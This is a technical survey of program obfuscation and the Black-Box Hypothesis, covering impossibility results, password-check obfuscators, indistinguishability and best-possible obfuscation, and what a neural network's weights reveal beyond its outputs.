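Goldwasser and Kalai proved that no compiler can protect a broad group of programs they call filter functions, even when the side information is independent of the key. A typical filter function signs a logical formula only for a user who supplies values that make the formula true. They also proved that, when the side information depends on the key, either no compiler can protect pseudorandom functions, secure encryption or randomized signatures, or none can protect a simple kind of program that reveals one secret bit to anybody who solves a public puzzle.

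*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows more broadly that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, virtual black-box obfuscation fails for every family of pseudorandom functions when an attacker has side information, even if that information depends only on the public family and not on the key. iO is a weaker form of hiding that makes the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs for the same function impossible to tell apart efficiently. The result is surprising because cryptographers usually consider the existence of iO good news.

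The argument works because random-looking data cannot be compressed. Suppose the compiled program is at most 100,000 bits long and outputs one bit per input, and take a public list of a million inputs. If the million answers were truly random, the chance that they had a description that short would be about one in 2^900,000. The side information is another program, protected by iO. It accepts any program of up to 100,000 bits, runs it on the whole list, and scrambles the million answers with a secret key. An inspector feeds in the compiled code and gets the scrambled value. A tester can collect the same million answers through queries, but cannot turn them into a program short enough for the side program to accept.

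To prove that the tester can't find the scrambled value some other way, Bitansky and colleagues replace the answers with random ones and change the scrambling for that one list of answers. No short program produces the list, so the change never affects the side program's output, and by the definition of iO, nobody can efficiently detect it. The tester therefore has no access to the original value.

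Only the scrambled value leaks here. It is useless in itself, and somebody had to prepare the side program for this purpose. The theorem rules out a guarantee against all possible side information, but it doesn't imply that published code for an ordinary cipher reveals the key. Side information that depends on the function can do more harm. For any yes-or-no secret that queries don't reveal, Bitansky and colleagues construct side information that lets an inspector recover the secret from the code.

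The virtual black-box definition requires a simulator for each inspector, but not a way to find it. A stronger definition requires one universal simulator that receives any inspector's code and imitates it. Bitansky and colleagues show that this requirement, even for inspectors with no side information, is equivalent to allowing side information. If iO exists, the stronger guarantee is therefore also impossible for pseudorandom functions.

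Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues (2020) proved in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* that compiling programs into quantum states does not avoid the basic impossibility either. Their proof assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations with slightly wrong answers.

### Functions with nothing to leak

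If efficient queries can identify a function exactly, as with the exclusive-or circuit, its code has nothing more to leak. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, proved a converse for the strongest version of the virtual black-box requirement, in which the simulator must write a convincing compiled program from queries alone. Under this definition, a compiler can hide a function if and only if efficient queries can learn it. The proof uses the simulator as the learner. On any given input, each program it writes is right with probability of nearly 3/4 or more, so a majority vote among n² of its programs is almost certainly right on all inputs of n bits.

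Password checks fail this strongest test because they are not learnable, but they can still meet the usual yes-or-no requirement. The login program that stores f(password) may not meet it, since a one-way function can be hard to invert and still reveal half of the password's bits. In *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997), Canetti asked how a newspaper could print a string that lets readers check their answer to a puzzle but gives them no other help. Printing f(answer) for a fixed function f does not work, because f(answer) reveals information about the answer.

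In Canetti's solution, the newspaper picks a new random number r each time and prints a = r² and b = aʰ, where h is a hash of the answer and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. A reader hashes a guess, raises a to the power of that hash and compares the result with b. The proof that this hides everything except whether a guess is correct relies on strong variants of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that certain combinations of powers are hard to recognize.

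Wee used a more general assumption, a permutation that an efficient attacker can invert on only polynomially many of its 2ⁿ values. The compiled program stores 3n random strings and one bit for each. The compiler applies the permutation to the password zero times, once, twice and so on, and pairs each result with one of the random strings. The stored bit records whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is even or odd. A wrong password matches any one bit half the time, so a wrong 40-bit password has a one in 2¹²⁰ chance of matching all 120 bits.

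Ordinary cryptography assumes only that attacks take more than polynomial time, whereas Wee's permutation has to resist nearly everything short of brute force. Wee showed that a similarly strong assumption is unavoidable, without arguing that this one is plausible. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1 much faster than by trying all inputs. An inspector could apply it to a compiled password check to find a password that is mostly zeros, in cases where a tester would need too many queries to find it. Hiding a password check therefore depends on satisfiability being almost as hard as exhaustive search.

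Goldwasser and Kalai showed that a compiler that hides password checks also hides them from inspectors with independent side information. Alagic and colleagues point to later constructions for compute-and-compare programs, which run a computation on the input and check whether the result equals a secret target. These constructions are based on a variant of learning with errors.

| Functions | What code gives away beyond queries | Assumption | Source |
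|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly learnable from queries | Nothing about the function | None | Wee |
| The unobfuscatable family | The whole original source | One-way functions exist | Barak and colleagues |
| A constant-depth threshold version of that family | The whole original source | Factoring Blum integers is hard | Barak and colleagues |
| The robust family, from code that is right on just over half of inputs | The whole key | Trapdoor permutations exist | Bitansky and Paneth |
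| All pseudorandom functions, for inspectors with independent side information | At least one value that queries cannot supply | iO exists | Bitansky and colleagues |
| Password checks | Nothing, for inspectors seeking a yes-or-no fact | Strong Diffie–Hellman variants, or a permutation that is extremely hard to invert | Canetti; Wee |
| Compute-and-compare programs | Nothing, for inspectors seeking a yes-or-no fact | A variant of learning with errors is hard | Alagic and colleagues |

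## The hypothesis that code rarely helps decide what a function does

Most functions whose code must reveal more than testing does were designed by cryptographers to have that property. In the paper that contains their impossibility theorem, Barak and colleagues also conjectured that code gives no such advantage for questions about what a function does, when the circuit can be any circuit. This is the Black-Box Hypothesis, which they called a scaled-down version of Rice's theorem.

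### The formal statement

Let F be a yes-or-no property of functions with n input bits and one output bit. Impagliazzo and colleagues define two ways of deciding it:

- A **white-box** algorithm receives the description of a circuit C and answers whether the function that C computes has F.
- A **black-box** algorithm receives the number n and an upper bound m on the size of some circuit for the function f. It can query f, and it answers whether f has F.

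Both may make random choices. Both must be right with probability at least 2/3 in every case, and both must finish in polynomial time, measured for the inspector by the length of the description and for the tester by n + m. If wbBPP and bbBPP are the sets of properties that such algorithms can decide, the hypothesis is that, for every F,

F ∈ wbBPP if and only if F ∈ bbBPP.

An inspector can decide anything a tester can, because the inspector can run the circuit to answer the tester's queries. The inspector can have an advantage only on functions that have fairly small circuits. If the smallest circuit for f has a size close to 2ⁿ, the inspector needs about that long just to read it, and in that time the tester can query f on every input.

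### Does the circuit ever output 1?

The standard test case is whether a circuit with n input bits outputs 1 on any input. As with the password, a tester can only search, and needs at least 2ⁿ/3 queries to be right with probability 2/3. For n = 100, that is about 4 × 10²⁹ queries. Knowing that the circuit is small helps little, since a circuit that outputs 1 on only one input needs no more than 199 gates.

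For an inspector, deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem, or Circuit-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, because one run of the circuit confirms that an input works. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. If P equalled NP, an efficient inspector could solve Circuit-SAT but no efficient tester could, so the hypothesis would be false. Proving the hypothesis would therefore also prove that P differs from NP.

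Even a fairly slow algorithm for Circuit-SAT would refute the hypothesis. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, use the question of whether a circuit outputs 1 on some input that begins with a long row of zeros. Suppose an algorithm could solve Circuit-SAT with j inputs in about 2^√j steps, which is far slower than polynomial time. In a circuit with 1,024 inputs, the first 924 of them fixed at zero, the inspector could search the remaining 100 in about 2¹⁰ steps, times some polynomial in the circuit's size. The tester would still need about 10³⁰ queries. If the number of free inputs grows as the square of log₂ n, where n is the total number of inputs, the inspector's time stays polynomial while the tester's grows faster than any polynomial.

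A fast algorithm for Circuit-SAT would also prove a limit on what small circuits can compute. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, a 2011 paper, describes a theorem attributed to Albert Meyer that if Circuit-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, then some function computable in exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits.

### Why the unobfuscatable programs do not refute it

For any function in the unobfuscatable family, an inspector can read the first bit of the function's secret from any equivalent code, and no efficient tester can guess it. Functions outside the family have no secret, so the question makes no sense for them. Barak and colleagues therefore refuted only a "promise" version of the hypothesis, in which the circuit is guaranteed to come from a restricted set and the inspector may give any answer for circuits outside it. This refutation assumes that one-way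 functions exist.

The full hypothesis has no such guarantee. An inspector has to give the same answer for any two circuits that compute the same function, even if that function is outside the family, but the method for extracting the secret might give different answers for two such circuits.

One possible repair is to define the property for all functions, so that f has it if f belongs to the family and its secret begins with 1. The inspector would extract a candidate source program and then check that it agrees with the given circuit on every input. This check amounts to solving Circuit-SAT, because the exclusive-or of the two circuits outputs 1 exactly where they disagree. A cleverer check probably won't avoid the problem, because Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that if only functions with small circuits have a property, and at least one function of each input length has it, then an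 efficient inspector for that property would yield small circuits for Circuit-SAT.

Barak and colleagues also looked to the older theory of programs with unlimited running time, where a program's length is often all that an inspector learns from the code beyond what testing shows. They proved that a tester who knows the length can match any inspector in this setting, even under a promise. A tester who doesn't know the length can't always do so. Suppose every program either outputs 0 everywhere or outputs 1 on some input smaller than the length of the shortest program for the same function. An inspector can tell which kind a program is by measuring its length and trying every input up to that length, but a tester without the length never knows when to stop. Under the Black-Box Hypothesis, the tester is given the size, so this counterexample doesn't apply.

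### What a counterexample would give away

Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT is fairly easy. The argument above covers one direction, that the hypothesis is false if Circuit-SAT is fairly easy. In support of the other direction, they show that many kinds of counterexample to the hypothesis would lead to a surprisingly good way to solve Circuit-SAT.

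Their theorem concerns the sensitivity of a property F at a function f, which is the number of entries in f's table where flipping that entry alone changes the answer. "Ever outputs 1" has the greatest possible sensitivity, 2ⁿ, at the all-zero function, because changing any single 0 to a 1 changes the answer. High sensitivity makes testing slow, since a tester who skips even one sensitive entry can't know which answer is right.

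Suppose an efficient inspector can decide F, and F has sensitivity at least 2^(δn), for some fixed δ > 0, at a function f\* that has a circuit of subexponential size (smaller than 2^(εn) for every ε > 0, once n is large enough). Then, by the theorem, subexponential circuits can solve Circuit-SAT for n-input circuits of subexponential size.

The proof uses the inspector to test whether a circuit C, which outputs 1 on at most one input, is satisfiable. It combines C with a circuit for f\* by exclusive-or. If C never outputs 1, the combined circuit still computes f\*. If C outputs 1 on one input, the combined circuit computes f\* with that entry flipped. When that entry is sensitive, the inspector's answer changes, which shows that C is satisfiable.

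An arbitrary circuit C may output 1 on many inputs, so the proof first isolates one of these solutions. It does this by adding random parity conditions to the circuit, a method Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986. Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions, and the process produces a list of n circuits. If C is satisfiable, then with probability at least 1/2 some circuit on the list has exactly one solution; otherwise, none has any. The proof then flips a random selection of the input bits to move the solution to a random position, which is a sensitive entry with probability s/2ⁿ, where s is the sensitivity at f\*.

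One attempt therefore succeeds with probability at least s/2ⁿ⁺¹. If half of all entries are sensitive, this lower bound is 1/4, and twenty attempts miss a satisfiable circuit at most about 0.3 percent of the time. With n = 100 and s = 2⁹⁰, the bound falls to 1/2,048. The chance of success can be exponentially small. When it is, Impagliazzo and colleagues use an amplification method by Ramamohan Paturi and Pavel Pudlák to raise it without making the circuits too large.

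The result is a separate circuit for each input length, with a suitable f\* built in, and the proof gives no method for finding f\*. These circuits would still contradict the version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that allows a different circuit for each length. The ordinary version is that even a restricted form of satisfiability takes exponential time, and most researchers believe it, according to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*.

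The strongest result is for symmetric properties, which depend only on how many inputs produce a 1, such as whether that number is odd or whether it exceeds a million. Every non-trivial symmetric property has sensitivity of at least 2ⁿ/2 at some function of the form "output 1 if the input, read as a number, is below k", which has a small circuit. An efficient inspector for any such property would give polynomial-size circuits for Circuit-SAT. Chapman and Williams point out that if inspectors and testers are both polynomial-size circuits, the hypothesis holds for symmetric properties exactly when Circuit-SAT has no polynomial-size circuits.

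Borchert and Stephan had already shown that every non-trivial counting property of this kind is at least as hard as any NP problem whose instances never have more than one solution. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* extends their work.

### After the proof of the sensitivity conjecture

The sensitivity conjecture says that every property that takes many queries to decide also has high sensitivity at some function, with the two quantities differing by at most a fixed power. It was still unproven in 2017, so Impagliazzo and colleagues had to assume that a property that takes exponentially many queries has exponential sensitivity at some function. Hao Huang proved the conjecture in 2019, which makes that assumption unnecessary.

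Their theorem also needs that function to have a small circuit, and Huang's proof doesn't show that it does. Buhrman, Patro and Speelman (2019), in *The Quantum Strong Exponential-Time Hypothesis*, describe a property that shows how much this requirement matters. The property is 0 for every function with a circuit below some polynomial size, and for all other functions it is the parity of the number of 1s in the function's truth table. It is extremely sensitive at complicated functions, but anyone who knows that the function has a circuit below that size can answer 0 without looking at the code or making a query.

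For monotone properties, where adding 1s to the table can change the answer in only one direction, the sensitivity conjecture had already been proved, and Impagliazzo and colleagues could work out both cases. Suppose a deterministic inspector can efficiently decide a monotone property that takes more than polynomially many queries. If the property's sensitive functions have small circuits, then Circuit-SAT has subexponential circuits at infinitely many input lengths. If they don't, the inspector can be turned into an efficient test that accepts only the tables of functions that need large circuits, which would imply that NP contains every problem that efficient randomized algorithms can solve. Most complexity theorists already expect this, so the second case gives no reason to doubt that a counterexample exists. The conjecture that only an easy Circuit-SAT could make the hypothesis false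 thus remains unproved, and Chapman and Williams still called the hypothesis itself "a major open problem" in 2021.

### Simpler circuits and weaker inspectors

Reading the code is known to help for some restricted kinds of code. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of alternatives, each of which requires certain inputs to be 1 and others to be 0. An inspector can tell whether the formula is ever true by looking for an alternative that doesn't require the same input to be both 0 and 1. The plain password circuit is a DNF formula with one alternative, so its password is easy to read. *Fine-Grained Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses DNF formulas as an example of code that isn't "obfuscated enough" for the limits on queries to apply to inspectors.

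Impagliazzo and colleagues give another case in which the hypothesis fails, and their proof needs no unproved assumption. A read-once branching program is a flowchart that consults each input bit at most once along any path. It outputs 1 on some input exactly when a path leads from the start to an accepting end, which is easy to determine from the chart but takes exponentially many queries without it. Monotone read-once formulas, by contrast, use only AND and OR and mention each input once. About n² queries completely identify such a formula with n inputs, so its code adds nothing about the function.

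Chapman and Williams vary the inspector as well as the code, and prove some versions of the hypothesis outright. One version concerns inspectors that are constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which are too weak to compute the parity of a string y. If such an inspector could recognise a property that some circuit K has and the all-zero function lacks, it could be used to compute parity. Given y, one can write a circuit that contains y as a constant and outputs K(x) AND parity(y). This circuit computes the same function as K if the parity is 1, and the all-zero function otherwise, so the inspector's verdict would be the parity of y. Such inspectors therefore can't decide any non-trivial property of general circuits. But they are also too weak to run the circuits they receive, so the theorem is weak evidence about an analyst who can both run a network and study its weights.

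Buhrman and colleagues make a more demanding conjecture about quantum computers. They propose that, for a large class of properties, having the code doesn't reduce the running time below the number of queries a quantum tester would need. That number is about 2^(n/2) for satisfiability and about 2ⁿ for parity. They exclude properties that become easier merely because the function has a small circuit. Chen and colleagues show that parity and majority aren't among these exceptions for suitable classes of circuits, provided there are sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions that quantum computers can't break.

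### Asking whether a network ever does something

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network ever produces a forbidden output. Adding a small circuit that outputs 1 when the output is forbidden turns this question into Circuit-SAT. Any circuit can also be rewritten as a network of similar size, so the problem for networks in general is as hard as Circuit-SAT. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient method of reading weights can answer the question correctly for every network. The same is true of any other property of the function that efficient testing can't determine.

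But nobody needs to analyse every network. The networks people use come from training and so form a restricted set, and the promise version of the hypothesis, which covers restricted sets, fails if one-way functions exist. That failure comes from specially built programs, so it doesn't show that trained networks are easy to read. It does mean that even a proof of the general hypothesis would not rule out a method that works on trained networks. Chapman and Williams note that formal verification, in which software checks a program's code for errors, depends on restrictions of this kind. Because the hypothesis concerns worst cases, it is also consistent with a method that is right about 99 percent of trained networks and wrong about the rest.

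A tester can use ten thousand random inputs to estimate how often a network gives some output to within about one percentage point, at 95 percent confidence, and so doesn't need the code at that precision. Whether the number of inputs that produce the output is above or below an exact threshold is a symmetric property, and the theorem about Circuit-SAT applies to it. Estimating the frequency of very rare events falls between these two cases, and there the exact amount of computation matters. The hypothesis ignores any saving that is only polynomial. If an inspector needs m steps and a tester needs m³, both count as efficient, although for m = 1,000,000 the inspector needs a million steps and the tester needs 10¹⁸.

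The hypothesis also doesn't apply to facts about how a program is written, such as Alice's choice of factoring method, because these facts aren't properties of the function the program computes.

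## Obfuscation that hides the form of a program but not its function

An obfuscator is most likely to succeed at hiding how an author wrote a program. The impossibility theorem concerns secrets in the program's input-output table. But many programs share the same table, and the theorem leaves open whether a compiler could erase all trace of which one the author chose. Those who hold that form can be hidden claim that it could. Someone reading the compiled code might then learn what the program does, but not how its author made it do so.

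### Two circuits for one function

The exclusive-or of two bits x and y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two circuits compute it with five gates each:

- Circuit A: (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)
- Circuit B: (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y)

Circuit A tests for the two cases in which the answer is 1. Circuit B tests that at least one input is 1 and at least one is 0. When both inputs are 1, the two AND gates in A output 0 and 0, while the two OR gates in B output 1 and 0. Anyone who can measure those wires can tell the circuits apart, even though both circuits give the same output for every input.

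Barak and colleagues defined an indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) as a compiler O that keeps the function, lengthens the program at most polynomially, and makes such pairs look alike. For every efficient reader A there must be a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size k that compute the same function,

| Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1] | ≤ α(k).

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between circuit A and circuit B, obfuscates the chosen circuit and hands over the result. Even a reader who knows both originals can't guess which one was chosen noticeably better than chance. The circuits must have equal size because an obfuscator that may lengthen programs only polynomially can't make a five-gate circuit look like every larger one. The author can always pad the smaller circuit with idle gates, such as pairs of NOT gates that cancel.

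The impossibility proof does not rule out this definition, because the proof compares two programs that differ on one input and iO covers only programs that agree on every input. Barak and colleagues also proposed a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, which covers such pairs. Under it, anyone who can tell the two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which they disagree.

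### Canonical forms

One way to hide how a program was written is to rewrite it in a canonical form, which depends only on the function it computes. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, give the example of the polynomial (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶. Multiplying it out gives a sum of eight terms, from 32x¹⁵y to 32xy¹⁵. Any other formula for the same polynomial expands to the same eight terms, so the sum doesn't reveal which formula the author used. With n variables, however, the expanded sum can be exponentially longer than the original formula.

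Circuits have a canonical form that is short but takes very long to find. Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that goes through all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Any two circuits of equal size that compute the same function therefore produce the same output, and even a reader with unlimited time can't tell which was the original. But there are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to wire the 79 gates of a 40-bit password check, and the obfuscator might have to test each candidate on 2⁴⁰ inputs.

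Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, point out that this search would be fast if P equalled NP. The existence of iO alone would therefore not prove that any hard problems exist, whereas an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator would have yielded a one-way function.

For some restricted programs, finding the canonical form is easy. An ordered binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the input bits in a fixed order, each at most once along any path. Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that each function has a unique smallest diagram and that an efficient algorithm can find it from any reasonably small diagram for the function. The algorithm merges nodes that have identical continuations and removes any node whose two branches lead to the same node. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that the algorithm is therefore a fast and perfect obfuscator for these diagrams.

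Obfuscation that hides only a program's form may protect very little. The smallest decision diagram for a 40-bit password check is a chain of 40 nodes, one for each bit. At every node, one branch continues along the chain and the other leads to 0. Publishing this diagram in place of the author's original hides how the original was arranged, but anyone can read the password by following the branches that continue the chain.

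For general circuits, Jain and colleagues describe iO as a *pseudo*-canonical form, by analogy with pseudorandom numbers, which only need to look random to efficient tests. The obfuscated versions of A and B can differ, as long as no efficient algorithm can tell which came from which. Unless all circuits have canonical forms that are easy to compute, such an obfuscator must make random choices. If it didn't, it would always turn some pair of equivalent circuits into the same two different outputs, and anyone who knew both originals could identify which one had been obfuscated by running the obfuscator on each and comparing the results.

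### The best that any rewriting could do

The definition of iO is about pairs of programs, and it names nothing that the obfuscated code keeps secret. Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition that is easier to interpret. An obfuscator O is best-possible if for every efficient reader L there is an efficient simulator S such that, for all circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size and function,

L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are indistinguishable to every efficient test.

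Here L may output anything, not only a single bit. The simulator has the full text of C₂, which can be any equivalent program of that size, whereas the simulator in the virtual black-box definition could only make queries. So if a reader can extract something from the obfuscated code, someone could also have extracted it from every program of that size that computes the same function.

For efficient obfuscators, the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and L is an algorithm that extracts something from O(C₁). Given an equivalent program C₂, the simulator S obfuscates it and runs L on the result, so S(C₂) = L(O(C₂)). If this output differed noticeably from L(O(C₁)), running L would distinguish O(C₁) from O(C₂), which indistinguishability obfuscation rules out. Anyone who has an equivalent program can therefore obfuscate it and run L to learn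 whatever L extracts from O(C₁).

For the converse, suppose that O is best-possible and consider a reader who returns the obfuscated code unchanged. Given C₂, the simulator for this reader must produce something indistinguishable from O(C₁). The definition also covers the case where both circuits are C₂, so the same output must be indistinguishable from O(C₂). If no efficient test gains an advantage of more than ε in either comparison, none can distinguish O(C₁) from O(C₂) with an advantage of more than 2ε.

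The first half of this proof requires O to be efficient, because the simulator has to run it. That half therefore doesn't apply to the slow obfuscator that searches for the first equivalent circuit.

Padding makes iO's equal-size requirement less restrictive. Suppose a clever obfuscator turns the 79-gate password check into one with 10,000 gates. Someone who has only iO can add idle gates to the original check until it also has 10,000, then apply iO. The result is indistinguishable from iO applied to the clever obfuscator's output. Applying iO to that output reveals nothing that the output itself didn't, because anyone who had it could have applied iO themselves. Barak and colleagues used this argument to prove that efficient iO, after enough padding, is as good as any other obfuscator whose output length depends only on the input length.

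Canetti and Wee had already shown how to hide passwords under strong assumptions. If those assumptions hold, applying iO to a sufficiently padded plain check also hides the password, and the person applying it doesn't need to know either construction. The decision diagram revealed the password because the obfuscator had to output another diagram, and every diagram for that function reveals it. Without padding, iO guarantees only that an obfuscated 79-gate check reveals no more than other 79-gate checks for the same password, which may all be easy to read.

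An obfuscator may also have to hide steps that it can't simplify. Goldwasser and Rothblum illustrate this in an idealized world where all programs can call a public random function R. Their example is a password check that openly stores a random string r and the value of R on the password joined to r. The check applies R to each guess joined to r and compares the result with the stored value. The obfuscator doesn't know the password either, so its output still has to make these calls, and a reader who sees them learns r. An equivalent check with another random string would make different calls, so the reader can tell the two apart. Best-possible obfuscation is therefore impossible in that world. An ordinary program has no such labeled calls, but the obfuscator still has to disguise the computation that replaces them.

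### Readers with unlimited time

The obfuscator for decision diagrams works even against readers with unlimited computing time. Goldwasser and Rothblum gave strong evidence that nothing similar exists for circuits, or even for 3-CNF formulas, which are lists of conditions on at most three variables each that must all hold. If these formulas had a statistically best-possible obfuscator, meaning one against which even a test with unlimited time gains at most a small advantage, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a series of classes of problems, each containing the one before, that starts with P and NP. Complexity theorists generally expect that it never stops growing.

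The proof is simplest for a perfect obfuscator, whose output has exactly the same distribution as the simulator's. To prove that a formula φ has no solution, someone writes a formula ψ of the same size that obviously has none, then gives random choices r and r′ for which the simulator's output on φ with r is identical to its output on ψ with r′. If φ has no solution, the two formulas compute the same function, so the simulator's outputs on them have the same distribution and such choices exist. If φ has a solution, the simulator's outputs on the two formulas compute different functions and can never be identical. Every unsolvable formula would therefore have a short, quickly checkable proof that it has no solution, which would collapse the hierarchy. For obfuscators that are only nearly perfect, Goldwasser and Rothblum instead test how far the two distributions overlap.

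An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) is also best-possible, so the theorem applies to efficient statistical iO too. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, an efficient obfuscator for general circuits can hide their form only from readers with limited computing time.

Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Circuit complexity and functionality*, approach the same problem through physics. Their ideal obfuscator would output a circuit drawn uniformly at random from all equivalent circuits of a given size, rather than the first one. They study reversible circuits, in which every gate has an inverse, and estimate that the number of equivalent circuits grows exponentially with the number of spare gates. Each pair of spare places can hold a gate and its inverse, which cancel out. On ten wires, the three standard kinds of reversible gate can be placed in 460 ways, so 20 spare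 places allow at least 460¹⁰ circuits, or about 4 × 10²⁶.

*Partial-indistinguishability obfuscation using braids* (2012) observes that removing such pairs already erases a little of what the author wrote. Drawing uniformly is much harder. One might try to shuffle a circuit by repeatedly replacing a few neighboring gates with an equivalent group. Chamon and colleagues argue that, for some pairs of equivalent circuits of equal size, no feasible number of these replacements can turn one into the other, unless every unsolvable formula has a short proof that it is unsolvable.

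### What the code still reveals

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *On Virtual Grey Box Obfuscation for General Circuits*, compare definitions of obfuscation by what a simulator needs in order to match an efficient reader of the code. Best-possible obfuscation fits into the same comparison:

| Definition | Simulator's computing time | What the simulator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual black-box | Polynomial | Answers to polynomially many queries |
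| Virtual grey-box | Unlimited | Answers to polynomially many queries |
| Indistinguishability | Unlimited | The complete input-output table |
| Best-possible | Polynomial | The code of any equivalent program of the same size |

The simulator for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can query the program on every input, search for a circuit of the right size that matches all the answers, obfuscate that circuit, and run the reader's algorithm on the result. An efficient reader of the obfuscated code therefore learns only what can be derived from the program's size and its complete table of inputs and outputs.

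Writers often shorten this to the claim that iO reveals only a program's input-output behavior. Chamon and colleagues, for instance, write that an obfuscated program gives an efficient adversary no information "except for its functionality". The claim is correct only if it refers to the whole table of inputs and outputs. The code can reveal a row of that table that no feasible series of queries would reach, so someone reading it may learn more than they could by running the program.

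The unobfuscatable family shows the difference between form and function. An inspector can find the family's secret γ from any equivalent circuit, including one that iO has produced. The inspector's method also recovers the original source, which is consistent with iO hiding a program's form because the method outputs the same standard circuit for every equivalent program. If the author had written an unusual version, the inspector would still recover the standard circuit and learn nothing about how the unusual one was written.

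This family doesn't rule out virtual grey-box obfuscation. A simulator with unlimited time can request the encrypted bits of the hidden input α, break the encryption and find γ with few queries. But unlimited time doesn't help it guess a password with few queries, and Bitansky and colleagues show that for password checks, grey-box protection amounts to virtual black-box protection.

Obfuscation is more likely to hide parts of the code that don't affect the program's table of inputs and outputs. It removes comments, as well as watermarks that don't change what the program computes, such as a buyer's name that a vendor embeds in each copy. Barak and colleagues proved that such watermarks and efficient iO can't both exist. If a watermark survived, checking for it would distinguish the obfuscated marked copy from an obfuscated unmarked copy of the same length, which iO rules out. This argument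 doesn't apply if the vendor marks a copy by changing its output on one random input, because the copies then compute different functions.

Alice, who wants to sell a program without revealing her fast factoring method, may get less protection. iO would hide which method she used if another method gave a program of similar size for the same function. But the older methods are slow, so they need very large circuits. If every program of similar size relies on her discovery, the definition of iO doesn't guarantee that the discovery stays hidden.

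### Two networks with the same outputs

The weights of a neural network can reflect the same kind of choice. Each of these networks computes the exclusive-or of two bits with two hidden ReLU units:

- Network A: ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)
- Network B: ReLU(x + y) − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1)

Network A has one unit for each case in which the answer is 1. Network B counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. When both inputs are 1, the hidden units output 0 and 0 in network A, and 2 and 1 in network B. An owner can write both networks as circuits that accept only bits, pad them to equal size and apply iO to one. No efficient reader can then tell which network the owner obfuscated. The guarantee would not apply if the circuits also accepted larger numbers, because the inputs 2 and 0 give 2 in network A and 0 in network B.

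If a function has only four possible inputs, its owner could hide the program's internal steps by publishing a table of inputs and outputs instead. A large network has too many possible inputs to list in a table, so hiding its internal steps this well would take a general obfuscator.

When a network isn't obfuscated, inspecting its internal units can quickly answer a question that testing its outputs cannot. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network of four noisy units, in which signals feed back, with a chain in which signals only move forward. Two time steps after an input, both networks produce each output with the same probability, so no number of trials that test only the output at that point can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials,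 and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

Separately trained networks seldom compute exactly the same function. He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) was enough to carry the answer to a task, while another run needed five. The two runs were right 99 and 97 percent of the time, so they don't compute the same function, and iO would not be guaranteed to hide which was which.

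A network may have more than one correct explanation even when its weights are public. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists 56 depth-three logic formulas that compute exclusive-or and finds that four of them fit the internal activity of the same small network.

### When a hidden difference matters

Two networks that give the same output on every input will act alike in every situation their inputs can represent, so someone who only wants to know what a finished network will do has no reason to care which one is running. Rare or malicious behavior changes a network's outputs on some inputs, even if no tester ever finds them, so iO does not guarantee that such behavior stays hidden.

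Internal differences between networks that compute the same function can start to matter when a developer rounds the weights or trains the network further. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies two-layer linear networks whose weights can change continuously without affecting the output. The resulting networks differ in how sensitive they are to noise and in how easily an analyst can decode information from their hidden layers. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but a small disturbance to the unit's output then shifts the result by only a tenth as much.

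Other questions are directly about a system's internal workings. Integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness, identifies consciousness with a quantity φ that depends on how a system's parts influence one another. He and colleagues calculate that φ is 0.28 bits for their recurrent network and zero for the chain. They also prove that for every recurrent network, there is a feed-forward network with φ = 0 and the same input-output behavior at any chosen delay. If the theory were right, outputs could not settle whether such a system is conscious. Knowing the original network wouldn't settle whether an obfuscated version is conscious either, because the obfuscated version is a new mechanism with its own φ.

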